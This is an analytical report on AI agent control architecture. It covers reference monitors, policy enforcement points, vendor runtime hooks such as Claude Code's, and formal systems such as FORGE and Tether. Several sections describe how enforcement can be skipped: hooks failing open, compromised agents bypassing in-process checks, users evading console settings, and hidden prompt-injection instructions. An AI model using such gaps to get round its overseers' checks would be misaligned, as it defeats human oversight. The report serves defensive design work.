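# Who Should Own the Enforcement Point When Safety Controls Run on Vendor Agent Runtimes

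## What is an enforcement point, and what does it mean to own one?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as reading files, running commands, querying databases and sending messages. Organisations that use agents usually set policies limiting what the agents may do, such as a rule that customer records stay inside the company. A rule takes effect only if some component in the path of the agent's actions can allow or block them. That component is the enforcement point. In many agents that companies use today, it sits inside software that the agent's vendor wrote and sometimes also runs. A security team, an auditor or a regulator may then depend on a component that the vendor can change, skip or withdraw, even when the vendor is one of the parties they want to check.

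### One email from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks the company's agent to email a file of customer records to an address at another firm.

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function that takes a context, such as text or images, and returns an output. The model has no mailbox or network connection. The software around it, called the agent runtime or harness, handles everything else. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) says a harness must have four things: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and control mechanisms, such as limits and verification. By this definition, whoever builds a runtime also builds its first set of controls.

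The runtime first assembles the context from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the employee's message, then passes it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the runtime to do something. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes such a loop phase by phase and treats the routing between these two outcomes as a separate step, directly after the model call. In this example, the model returns a tool call that specifies the email tool, the send operation, the recipient and the text.

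A checking system needs more than that. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for systems that check agent actions before they happen, defines an action as

a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts)

where t is the tool, op the operation, p the parameters, id the identities behind the request (the employee, the service account, the session), ctx everything that has happened in the session so far, and ts the time. The model's tool call supplies the first three. The surrounding software has to supply the rest.

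No email has been sent yet. The model has produced text in a fixed format, and the runtime still has to act on it. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model reasons and the runtime dispatches the tool calls. This division of labour does not require a check between the two. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a study of agents in regulated finance, contrasts this with ordinary network security, where every consequential request crosses a gateway that inspects and logs it. A tool call arises inside the agent's own execution, with "no inherent enforcement point between the model's decision and the tool's effect".

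Somebody therefore has to build an enforcement point, and a common way is to use a hook, a place in the runtime where the vendor lets outside code observe, and sometimes block, an event. Several coding agents offer hooks around tools, commands and file access, according to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026). In the email case, the runtime pauses before sending and hands the tool call to code that the company supplied. One of Errico's sample policies, which fits this case, denies an email if the recipient is outside the company's domains and the session has already touched personal data. The company's code returns "deny", and the runtime drops the call and reports the refusal to the model. *Auditable Agents* (2026), which uses a similar email as its example, adds a last step in which the system issues a signed and timestamped record of the action, the policy evaluation and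 the outcome, whether the answer was allow or block.

That policy includes a clause about personal data because actions that may be fine individually can amount to a leak in sequence, such as reading the customer table and then emailing a partner. In Errico's worked example, the user asked only for a sales summary for the company's leadership, but the agent queried the customer table and then addressed an email to an outside partner. To catch this, the company's code needs the original request and the earlier steps, but it has only what the runtime passes to it.

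A line in the agent's instructions forbidding such emails would be much cheaper, but it would not be enforcement. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a prompt as a shift in probabilities: the forbidden email becomes less likely, and nothing stops it if the model proposes it anyway. The same work separates voluntary checks, which the agent calls and may skip, from enforced checks, which stand in the path of every action. (Computer security has an old name for the ideal version of the second kind, the reference monitor.)

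### Four functions, and where the split came from

The trace includes four jobs. Someone wrote the rule about outside recipients, and components judged this email against it, held the email back, and kept the record. One party can do all four jobs, or several parties can split them. For example, a bank's compliance office could write the rule, an independent tool maker's service could judge the email, the runtime vendor's program could hold it back, and a separate logging firm could keep the record.

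The distinction between deciding whether to allow an action and enforcing that decision is about thirty years old. The international framework for access control, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1996), separates a decision function, which applies policy rules to a request, from an enforcement function, which stands between the requester and the target on each access and carries out the decision. The rules come from a third source, the authority in charge of the security domain. IETF's *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (1997), a draft from November of that year, calls the two functions a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point.

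*A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) develops the idea of an enforcement point for routers that reserve bandwidth. When a router receives a request for capacity, it queries a policy server. The server returns a decision, which the router "must enforce" by granting or refusing the capacity. The router must query the server even when the request carries no policy information, so that nobody can avoid the control by leaving that information out.

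Later standards kept this arrangement. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) matches the internet engineers' terms to the ISO ones and adds a policy administration point, the component that creates the policy. NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, a guide to "zero trust" networks from the US standards agency, also separates the policy engine, which makes decisions, from the enforcement points. *Mandato* (2026) applies the XACML pattern to agents' tool calls. A separate service makes the decision, and the enforcement point is a small proxy between the agent and its tools. The proxy fails closed, meaning it refuses the call when the check is unavailable.

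Yavatkar and colleagues described a central policy server that decides for many routers within one administrative domain. An operator that runs both the server and the routers can rely on the word "must" because it is instructing its own equipment. With agents, if a customer runs the decision point and a supplier runs the enforcement point, the customer has to rely on the supplier's promise to carry out its decisions.

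The opposite gap, a decision with no enforcement behind it, is also common. According to an article for ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, many enterprises can already score risk, classify data or detect anomalies, but the workflow continues whatever the result because nobody has built an enforcement point into the live path.

### A test of ownership

Owning an enforcement point here means having four powers, each of which can be tested. Legal title does not determine ownership in this sense, because a company may own the laptop, hold the licence and pay for the agent but have no say over the code that stops an email.

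A party can change the component if it can alter the rule or the code, try the forbidden email again and get a different result. The party can switch the component off if it can disable the check without anyone else's help. It can see that the component ran if it can confirm that the check took place for a particular email on a particular day. It can prevent others from changing the component if the vendor's update, the employee's local settings and the agent's own commands all leave the check unchanged.

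The fourth power is the hardest to get, and a party can hold the other three without it. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, for example, is a library that checks an agent's actions from inside the same process as the agent. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the agent in its own work, installs and configures the library. But *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that a compromised agent, or any other code with access to the interpreter, could rewrite the policy state, skip the check or call the tools directly. *AgentKernel* proposes a rival design with the checks in a separate kernel, so its comparison may be biased, but the weakness follows from the shared process.

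When a vendor's hook calls a policy service on the company's own servers, the company can hold all four powers over the policy and the decision. It has less power over the hook. It may have a setting that turns the hook on or off, but the vendor writes the code and can alter or remove it. The company also can't fully see what the hook does. If the policy service receives no requests for an hour, its operator cannot tell whether the agent was idle or the hook did not fire. After the service returns "deny", the operator needs the vendor's report or another source, such as the company's own mail server, to know that the email was not sent.

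Ownership is often just as unsettled inside the company. The ISACA article finds that control over such checks rarely belongs to one team, and that part of it may rest on vendor control points the enterprise does not fully own. It recommends that security staff set the objectives, platform engineers build and run the shared path, and application teams connect their agents to it. This is a sensible division of work within one company, but it gives none of these teams power over the vendor's part.

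### Three deployments

How much of the test a deployer can pass depends largely on where the runtime runs and who wrote it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that escape human control, sorts agents by deployment and examines who holds which records. Three of the resulting categories matter here.

In the first, the deployer hosts the runtime on its own servers or in a rented cloud account, and typically calls a model through the model company's interface. The deployer manages the software around the model and the access controls, and can put checks in the code, on the network or in the operating system. Its own systems log the tool use, while the model company logs the model calls. If the deployer also runs an open-weight model locally, no vendor sees anything. This gives the deployer as much control as it can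 get, but it can leave a regulator with almost nothing to inspect. Bollinger and colleagues put the traces visible from outside at close to zero.

In the second deployment, a vendor's program runs on the deployer's machines. Bollinger and colleagues give the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Files, commands and tool calls stay on hardware that the deployer controls, while the reasoning happens on the vendor's servers. The deployer can watch the program from the operating system's kernel, where it would be hard for the agent to tamper with the records. But the hook is still the vendor's code, and a new version of the program can change it.

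In the third, the vendor hosts the whole agent and sells access to it. The customer sees a filtered view of its own activity through the vendor's reports. It does not see records of the model's calls or patterns across the vendor's other customers. Bollinger and colleagues call the ownership relationship "inverted": the vendor holds the consolidated records, and the customer in effect supplies the agent with tools and data.

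| | Deployer hosts the runtime | Vendor's program on the deployer's machines | Vendor hosts the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the policy | Deployer | Deployer, within the vendor's options | Deployer, within the vendor's options |
| Decides | Deployer | Deployer's code through a hook, or the vendor's built-in rules | Deployer's service if the vendor offers a hook, otherwise the vendor |
| Enforces | Deployer | Vendor's program, with the deployer's operating system as a backstop | Vendor |
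| Keeps the record | Deployer for tool use, model company for model calls | Deployer for local actions, vendor for model calls | Vendor, with a filtered view for the deployer |

The problem is clearest in the last column. For a hosted agent with a hook, Errico's specification leaves policy logic and decisions with the customer and the enforcement mechanism with the vendor. Even if the customer's rules and decisions are always correct, the vendor's code determines whether those decisions have any effect. The problem is milder in the middle column because the deployer at least holds the machine.

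A failure at Microsoft in early 2026 shows how this can go wrong without any ill will. Customers had set a data-protection policy to keep the Copilot Chat assistant away from email that carried certain confidentiality labels. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that a fault in the code let the assistant pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders anyway. Customers first reported it on 21 January, and Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February. The policy was in place throughout, but it was all the customers owned. They had even less control than a hook would have given them, because Microsoft's software both made the decision and enforced it.

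### Four things to distrust

Whether a vendor's hook is good enough depends on what the overseer (whoever is meant to check the agent or its vendor) is worried about. There are four possible worries, and a control that addresses one may do nothing about another.

The usual concern is the agent, because hidden text in a document can override a model's instructions, and a model can also drift from its task unprompted. Errico therefore treats the model and its orchestration software as untrusted. The vendor and the customer want the same thing here, and a hook that the agent cannot reach may serve both well. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which looks at coding agents, accepts that hooks are real controls but points out that they sit inside the runtime, so failures there can affect them too. A session that never loaded the rule still produces code changes, and nothing in those changes shows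 that the rule was missing.

The user may be the problem instead. The employee in the email example might intend the leak, or might prefer a tool that the company never approved. Bollinger and colleagues discuss the second case as "shadow AI", and no hook in the approved runtime will catch it.

An overseer can doubt the vendor's competence without suspecting bad faith, as the Copilot case shows. Such an overseer wants evidence that the check ran, and perhaps a second check that does not share the vendor's bugs.

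A vendor might also deliberately leave a hook incomplete, because checks slow the product down or put customers off, or because it prefers that outsiders see less. Errico notes that vendors have limited incentive to build such hooks unless customers demand them. Bollinger and colleagues want monitoring that is independent of the leading AI developers and funded from outside the industry. Neither work documents a vendor sabotaging a hook, so the case for this worry rests on incentives. It is still the worry that a regulator has most reason to take seriously, and the one that a vendor's hook does least to resolve. Errico's specification lists the orchestration software as untrusted, yet for hosted agents it has to put the enforcement point inside the vendor's runtime. Errico calls the resulting dependence on the vendor a significant trust assumption, which the specification's other three architectures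 do not need. An overseer who distrusts only the agent or the user can accept that assumption, but one who distrusts the vendor cannot, because it presumes that the vendor is trustworthy.

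## What makes an enforcement mechanism trustworthy?

The problem of relying on a supplier's enforcement code is older than AI agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, but it did not control the manufacturers whose operating systems would have to keep users' data separate. It asked a panel of specialists for a research plan, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's conclusions. The central idea was the reference monitor, which designers of agent controls still measure their work against.

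### Three requirements

A reference monitor checks every attempt to use a file, device or program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson requires the hardware and software that implement it to be tamperproof, to run on every access, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

The mechanism must be tamperproof because it protects nothing if an attacker can alter it. It must also run on every access. If some programs are exempt from the check, Anderson counts them as part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamperproof and small enough to verify. Size matters because somebody has to establish that the mechanism works in all cases, and trying to break in can't establish that. Every known team that had attacked the systems of the day had succeeded, but even a failed attack would only have left the system's security unknown.

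Anderson applies the requirements to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register acted as a sort of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran in a mode that suspended the register's check. If the operating system itself is considered the reference monitor, it was far too big, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions with its supporting software, and several teams had already broken into it.

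Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned experience of this kind into eight design principles. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, because nobody tries forbidden paths in normal use, so a flaw that opens one goes unnoticed. Fail-safe defaults mean refusing any access that no rule permits. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually blocks legitimate work, so someone notices, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access may let things through for years. Saltzer and Schroeder offer the principles as warnings and say that a design that violates one needs careful review.

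The standard is well known but seldom compulsory. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes a reference monitor, and the text in CSF Tools' *AC-25* repeats Anderson's three requirements almost word for word. But the control is in none of the catalogue's low, moderate or high baselines, so an organisation that follows a baseline need not adopt it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that some principles had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation "have failed to thrive".

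### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) described the limits of monitors that observe a program's steps as they happen and can intervene only by stopping the program before a forbidden step. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done instead.

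Let σ stand for one run of the program, and let P(σ) mean that the run obeys the policy. Schneider derives three conditions:

- The policy must judge each run on its own, because the monitor only ever observes one.
- If a partial run τ breaks the policy, every continuation must break it as well: if P(τ) is false, then P(τσ) is false for every σ. The program might end right after τ, so the monitor cannot wait to find out whether later steps would put things right.
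- A run that breaks the policy must do so after some finite number of steps. If P(σ) is false, it is already false for some initial part of σ.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider showed that no monitor of this kind can exactly enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

His example is a two-state machine that forbids sending a message after reading a file. The version below adapts it to the rule "no outside message after reading a confidential file".

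| Current state | Agent reads a confidential file | Agent sends a message outside | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (start) | Allow, move to Exposed | Allow, stay in Clean | Allow, stay in Clean |
| Exposed | Allow, stay in Exposed | No permitted move, so block | Allow, stay in Exposed |

Suppose an agent reads a public price list, emails a partner firm, reads the customer table, emails a colleague and then emails the partner again. The machine stays in Clean for the first two steps and moves to Exposed at the third. It allows the email to the colleague but blocks the second email to the partner, even if it is identical to the first. A single bit stores all the history the rule needs.

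That bit is correct only if the monitor receives a report of every read. If the agent opens the customer table with a shell command that the runtime does not report, the machine stays in Clean and allows the leak, even though the hook on the email tool worked. A vendor can therefore disable a rule about emails by changing what its runtime reports about files.

The rule also blocks too much. Once the agent has read the customer table, it can't even tell the partner that the office is closed on Monday. The company wants to block only messages that depend on the confidential data, meaning those that would have been different if the data had been different. Checking for that dependence requires comparing several possible runs, so this policy fails the first condition. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule, which implies that no such flow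 occurs.

Some other policies can't be enforced because no finite run can violate them. For example, if the policy is "The agent must eventually notify the customer", the agent could always send the notice later. Adding a 24-hour deadline turns the policy into a safety property, but a monitor that can only stop the agent still can't make it send the notice.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which are monitors that can allow, withhold or insert actions. It requires that a monitor's output always obey the policy and that the monitor preserve the meaning of any run that already obeys it. The paper proves that edit automata can meet both requirements for some policies that are not safety properties.

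A company might require an entry in a disclosure register for every outside email, while its agent sends the email first and writes the entry afterwards. Once the email goes out, the run breaks the rule until the agent writes the entry. A monitor that can only allow or stop must either risk an unregistered email or stop a run that would have complied. An edit automaton can hold the email until the agent writes the entry, then release both. This works only when the agent can continue without the result of the held action, which usually rules out database queries because the agent needs the answer to choose its next step. The runtime must also let outside code hold an action and release it later, which a hook that accepts only "allow" or "deny" doesn't do.

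### Checks inside the program

The classic reference monitor runs outside the program, usually in the operating system, where it handles files, memory and network connections. Schneider calls these resources a coarse basis for deciding what a program should be allowed to do. A rule about customers, recipients or refunds depends on information that exists only inside the application.

One answer was the inlined reference monitor, in which a tool rewrites the program before it runs and inserts a check before each relevant operation. For the two-state rule, the tool would add a variable, code to set it before each file read, and code to test it before each send. The rewritten program must behave exactly like the original except where it stops a violation. The check has access to the application's own concepts, but it shares memory with the program it is supposed to restrain, so the tool must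 ensure that the program cannot overwrite the variable or jump past the test.

A runtime hook is a close descendant of the inlined monitor. Both put a check at a point inside the program where "email" and "recipient" mean something. They differ mainly in who chooses that point. A party that distrusts a program can rewrite it to add an inlined monitor and choose where the checks go, but with a vendor's hook, the program's author chooses the places and the customer supplies code to run there.

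### Three agent systems from 2026

Several recent systems apply reference monitor theory to agents, and three come with a detailed account of what is proved and what is assumed.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which is close to a traditional inlined monitor. FORGE weaves its own checks into the code that calls the model and dispatches tools, so it does not depend on hooks the vendor chooses to offer. It also keeps a graph of which messages and tool results may have influenced which later steps. Users write rules in Datalog, a database query language. One sample rule blocks an outside email if both untrusted input and secret data appear among its ancestors in the graph. This rule is narrower than the two-state rule. It is still cautious, because FORGE treats each model output as dependent on every message in the history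 the model received.

The researchers compared agents with and without FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in tool outputs. All the agents used a prompt that repeats the user's request. FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%, a large loss for many businesses. When the researchers excluded attacks whose tool calls FORGE had blocked, the remaining successes came through the agent's final written answer, which this deployment did not check.

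*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) focuses on permissions that run out, such as the right to send one email. Changing such permissions can break workflows that used to work. Suppose a list allows one deletion of file B and then one deletion of file A, and an administrator widens the first entry to cover either file. The agent can now delete A twice, but if it deletes A first, that uses up the first entry and a later deletion of B fails. Agenra checks whether a change keeps existing workflows working. In a test with 51 changes, it certified all 21 that kept them working and none of the 30 that broke them. The code that decides on each call is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and the proofs cover the functions that actually run.

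*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) checks what shell commands do, because their effects are hard to predict from their text. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the requests the command makes to the operating system, and holds outgoing network traffic at a proxy. It then translates these records into actions such as "copy" or "upload" and tests them against a policy written in Lean. If the policy allows the actions, the changes take effect; otherwise Tether discards them. Labels follow the data, so when an agent copies a sensitive file into a harmless-looking report, Tether treats the report as sensitive too.

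On two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless runs. The scope excludes background processes and database operations, among other things. The proofs also don't cover the translation from system requests to actions, which the team checked with automated testing and by having an AI agent attack it. The first version let 40% of those attacks through, partly because it missed a way of giving one file two names, and the third version let none through.

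| | FORGE | Agenra | Tether |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the guarantees cover | A denied action never runs, provided that every relevant action reaches the monitor and the monitor's facts are accurate | The deployed decision code, including the origin of a call's arguments and the effect of policy changes | Policy evaluation, such as the rule that no added permission can override a required policy, and seven invariants of one policy |
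| What makes the check run every time | Coverage of the instrumented calls; raw network connections escape it | An assumption about the application | The sandbox, tracing and proxy, with a block on some channels they cannot trace |
| Trusted computing base | The instrumentation, the tracking of dependencies and the monitor | Python translation and dispatch code, the tools' behaviour, the Lean compiler and runtime | The operating system kernel, tracing layer, file-system overlay, proxy, translation code, and Lean's proof kernel, compiler and runtime |

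The last row lists the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. FORGE's list is the shortest, partly because it omits the operating system and language runtime that FORGE depends on. Tether's list includes a whole operating system kernel, and a modern kernel is many times larger than the system that Anderson considered too big to verify.

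All three come nearest to meeting the requirement that people can verify the mechanism, but only for the part that decides. They largely assume the other two requirements. Shivakumar and colleagues are particularly careful to say so. They require protection for the monitor and the code that dispatches its decisions, but acknowledge that their own barrier does not isolate arbitrary Python code. In this report's email example, they can prove that "deny" is the right answer, but they have to assume that the surrounding program will request the decision and enforce it.

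All three threat models cover a misled or hostile agent, and Tether's also covers a malicious user, but none covers the company that makes the runtime.

### Tamper-resistant against whom?

This omission matters for a vendor's hook, and the argument is short:

1. A mechanism resists tampering only by parties that lack the power to change it.
2. A vendor has the power to change its own runtime.
3. The hook is part of the runtime.
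4. Therefore the hook is not tamper-resistant against the vendor.

Every security design relies on the first premise, stated or not. An administrator can rewrite Tether's policy, and nobody counts this as a flaw, because the administrator is not the adversary. Anderson designed the reference monitor against a malicious user and treated the manufacturer as a separate danger. He wrote that when the manufacturer maintained the operating system, nobody could guarantee that it was free of "trap doors", hidden means of switching off the controls. The plan therefore called for the Air Force to remove the enforcement code from the manufacturer's control, by putting all the security functions in a few modules that fully cleared people would write in a secure environment.

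The second premise is strongest when the vendor hosts the agent, because the vendor can then change the running code at any time. It is weaker when the runtime is on the deployer's machine and the deployer can refuse updates. In that case the vendor cannot alter the installed copy, but it wrote that copy, so the deployer would have to inspect it to rule out a trap door. If the source code is open and the deployer builds the program itself, the vendor has little power over it, and the conclusion may no longer hold for that installation.

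The customer would have to verify more than the hook, which is only a few lines of code and would be easy to check. By Anderson's reasoning about exempt programs, any part of the runtime that can act without calling the hook belongs to the security apparatus, so the customer would have to verify that part too. In a program that can run commands, open files and connect to networks from many places, this may mean verifying most of the code, and doing so again after each update.

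Formal proofs don't help either. If a vendor built Tether into its own product, the proofs would hold for that version, but the vendor could still release another version without Tether.

The conclusion is about what a vendor could do and is not evidence that any vendor does it. It matters only to an overseer who is worried about the vendor.

### But everyone already trusts a chip maker

An obvious objection is that if a control had to resist its suppliers before anyone could rely on it, no control on an ordinary computer would qualify. Every deployer already depends on companies that could betray it. A chip maker could build a flaw into a processor, and an operating system maker could ship one in an update. FORGE, Agenra and Tether all run on products of this kind. The runtime vendor would be just one more supplier that the deployer has to trust.

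As the objection says, nobody can build a mechanism that resists everyone. Anderson's model also assumes that the hardware works properly. So the vendor's place in the trusted computing base doesn't by itself disqualify a hook. But a deployer that relies on a hook trusts the runtime vendor as well as the makers of the chip and the operating system. Whether this extra trust is reasonable depends on how much it covers, what the vendor stands to gain, and whether anyone can check.

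A runtime vendor could bypass a safety control more easily than a chip maker could. A processor has no representation of a confidential file or an outside recipient, so a chip maker that wanted to let one forbidden email through would first need a way to recognise it. The runtime vendor's code already handles the email as an email, with its recipient and text, so a small edit would be enough and could pass for an ordinary bug. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism gives a related reason for caution. It advises against making all users depend on one shared mechanism when each could have their own copy, because a user who is dissatisfied with a copy can replace it. A customer can replace its own policy service but not the runtime hook that calls it.

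The incentives also differ. A company that only makes chips has little to gain when an agent's action is missing from a customer's log, while a runtime vendor can have commercial reasons to leave a hook incomplete. This difference is smaller when one company sells both the operating system and the agent, as Microsoft does with Windows and Copilot. An overseer who distrusts such a company as an agent vendor has reason to worry about its operating system too.

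Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design, a mechanism should not depend on secrecy, partly so that a sceptical user can examine it before relying on it. A deployer can read the source code of an open kernel such as Linux, compile it and keep the same version for months, but the customer of a hosted runtime can do none of these things. Many processors and operating systems are closed too, so the difference is one of degree. Attestation might reduce it by providing hardware-backed evidence of what software a machine is running.

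I think the reply succeeds against hosted runtimes and is weaker against an open-source runtime that the deployer builds and runs itself.

 

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege suggests a way to use a supplier that nobody can fully verify. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different organisations can hold the keys, and then no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Schneider's work supports the same approach. Monitors in series enforce all their policies, so a second monitor can add restrictions but cannot loosen the first one's. In the email case, the company's own mail server could refuse the message even if the runtime ignored the company's "deny". To apply the two-state rule, however, the server would need information about whether the agent had already read the customer table, which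 may be available only from the vendor's runtime.

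## How do the hooks in vendor agent runtimes work, and what do vendors promise?

To apply the two-state email rule to a vendor's agent, a company usually depends on a hook to find out what the agent has read and to stop the email. Vendors' hooks differ in which actions they report, which answers they accept from the company's code and what happens when that code fails. Errico's February 2026 AARM specification sets five requirements for such hooks, which are useful for evaluating them.

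### Five requirements

Errico wrote the requirements for agents that run entirely on a vendor's servers, but they also fit a vendor's program on a customer's own machines:

1. The runtime calls the hook before every tool call and waits for the answer. A hook that runs in the background while the action proceeds doesn't qualify.
2. The runtime carries out the answer. It must accept "allow", "deny", "modify" (run the call with changed parameters), "step up" (pause until a person approves) and "defer" (suspend the call until more information arrives).
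3. The hook supplies at least the tool, the operation, the parameters, the user's identity and a session identifier.
4. The customer can get receipts, meaning signed records of each action, decision and outcome, for its own audit trail.
5. The customer can choose to fail closed when its policy service is slow or unavailable.

A vendor can meet the fail-closed requirement with a hook that fails open by default, as long as a setting can make it fail closed. Errico's general rules for compliant systems are stricter and forbid any mode that skips policy evaluation, so a customer that wants to comply has to find the setting and turn it on.

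Errico argues that vendors already have most of what they need to let customers restrict agents. Vendors let customers plug in tools that extend what an agent can do, and the same interface could carry rules that limit it, much as phone makers let employers install profiles that restrict company phones. But the specification doesn't yet define a message format, so two vendors can receive the same answer and handle it differently.

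### A release gate in Claude Code

In Anthropic's worked example for companies using Claude Code, an insurer releases new versions of its customer portal to three environments: development, staging (a rehearsal copy) and production. Claude Code reaches each environment through a separate Model Context Protocol (MCP) server with a tool called "release". MCP is a common format for connecting agents to outside tools. The insurer wants development releases to go straight through, a person to confirm each staging release, and production releases to need a change ticket that the release manager has approved.

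The company registers a hook in a settings file. The entry names a script to run, a pattern that matches the release tool on any server, and the event PreToolUse, which occurs just before a tool call runs. Claude Code triggers this event for every tool call except the one that ends a conversation.

Suppose the model proposes a production release. Claude Code pauses the call, starts the script and sends it structured text. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, this text includes identifiers for the session and the user's prompt, the working directory, the path to the conversation transcript, and the tool's name and inputs. Here the inputs are the version to release and the ticket number.

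The script picks a rule by the tool's name. For production, it looks up the ticket in the company's change system and checks whether the release manager has approved it for this exact version. If so, the script returns "allow" with the approver's name. If not, it returns "deny" with a reason that explains how to get approval. Claude Code passes the reason to the model, which can tell the engineer. For staging, the script returns "ask", and Claude Code shows the question to the person running the session. If the script has no rule for an environment, it returns "deny", in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

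Claude Code treats "ask" as a denial in automated runs because nobody is there to answer. The script therefore lets the company's automated pipeline release to staging from the main branch, where an engineer's approved merge already counts as the approval.

The insurer's script is the decision point and Claude Code is the enforcement point. The script can also rewrite a tool's inputs, so Claude Code accepts most of the answers on Errico's list. It is weaker at supplying context. Anthropic's sample event has no field for the user's identity, although a script on the employee's machine could look up who is logged in. The transcript is also a poor basis for a rule about earlier actions, because Claude Code writes it with a delay, so the latest messages may be missing. For the two-state email rule, the company would do better to have a hook record each file read as it happens, under the session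 identifier.

### When the script fails

When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code. By convention, 0 means success and anything else means failure, with 1 as the usual failure code. Claude Code departs from this convention for hooks on tool calls, where 2 blocks the call but 1 normally doesn't. Anthropic warns users about this because they may assume that a hook script that crashes with code 1 has blocked the call.

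Since version 2.1.295, a company can set an option called "onFailure" to "block", and the release gate does so.

| What the script does | Usual result | With "onFailure" set to "block" |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a valid answer and exits with 0 | Claude Code applies the answer | The same |
| Exits with 2 | Claude Code blocks the call | The same |
| Exits with 0 and returns nothing | Claude Code's ordinary permission rules decide | The same |
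| Exits with 1 and returns nothing | Ordinary permission rules decide | Claude Code blocks the call |
| Cannot start, or runs out of time | Ordinary permission rules decide | Claude Code blocks the call |

Letting work continue after a hook fails is suitable for many hooks. If a script that tidies code after each edit breaks, few companies would want all work to stop. But it is the wrong choice for a release gate. A typo in the script's path is enough to make the hook fail, and the release could then go ahead even though an engineer would see an error notice.

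The rules also depend on the type of hook and keep changing. For example, a hook can get its answer from an MCP tool instead of a script. Anthropic recently added to its reference that Claude Code refuses the call if it can't read the tool's answer. But if the tool reports an error, the call still goes ahead.

### What the gate takes on trust

Anthropic lists three limits of the release gate. All three arise because the script relies on information that the engineer, or whoever sets up the servers, can influence.

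The script recognises a release from the automated pipeline by a value that an engineer could also set in their own session. This matters little, because the engineer would only skip a question that they would have answered themselves. The script also tells the environments apart by server name, so if someone labelled a production server as development, the script would apply the development rule. Anthropic therefore advises that the production server check the ticket too.

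The most serious limit is that the script runs in the environment of the engineer's session, so an engineer who alters that environment can change the script's result, even for production. The hook system also lets a company reduce this risk by having Claude Code send the event to a policy service on the company's own server. The gate would still work only if the agent cannot write to the ticket records.

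Some hooks run only when a shell command matches a certain pattern. Anthropic describes this matching as best-effort and recommends Claude Code's built-in permission rules for a hard "allow" or "deny". The advice is sensible, but following it moves the decision from the customer's code into the vendor's.

### How the settings reach the machine

If the gate is in the project's own settings file, an engineer can switch it off. Anthropic therefore offers managed settings, which an administrator controls and which override the engineer's. Its sample settings for a regulated company allow only administrator-approved hooks and keep the hook script in a folder that only an administrator can change. They also confine shell commands to a sandbox, a restricted environment with a short list of permitted network addresses, because banning the agent's web tool wouldn't stop a shell command from reaching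 the internet. Hooks and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox.

A company can install managed settings with mobile device management (MDM), the software IT departments use to control company devices, or enter them in Anthropic's online console. Claude Code fetches settings entered in the console from Anthropic's servers at startup and checks for changes every hour.

If that fetch fails, Claude Code normally uses the last copy it saved. A machine that has never fetched the settings starts without them, although any settings from MDM still apply. Even when the fetch works, a new session may run briefly before the restrictions arrive. A company can close these gaps with a setting called "forceRemoteSettingsRefresh", which makes Claude Code exit if it can't get fresh settings, but then nobody can start work while Anthropic's server is unreachable. Anthropic can also impose a similar requirement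 on an organisation, so the customer does not fully control whether Claude Code fails open or closed.

Anthropic calls console delivery "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On an unmanaged device, a user can get around these settings without administrator rights. For stronger guarantees, Anthropic recommends delivery through MDM, where the operating system can protect the settings file from the user. Before a new hook delivered through the console takes effect in an interactive session, Claude Code asks the user to approve it and closes if they refuse.

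A company that sets policy through both the console and MDM can weaken its own controls by accident. By default, Claude Code checks the console first, and if it finds even one policy setting there, it ignores most of the MDM settings without a warning. MDM settings also don't reach sessions that Anthropic hosts in the cloud, so the customer's rules for those sessions go through Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic's software enforces them.

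Older builds of Claude Code ignore some settings or enforce them less completely, so a deployer can require a minimum version through managed settings. The deployer can also set a maximum version to hold back an update until it has tested the hooks. This gives the deployer some protection against the vendor's changes, but Claude Code itself applies the version limits, so the deployer still has to trust the installed copy.

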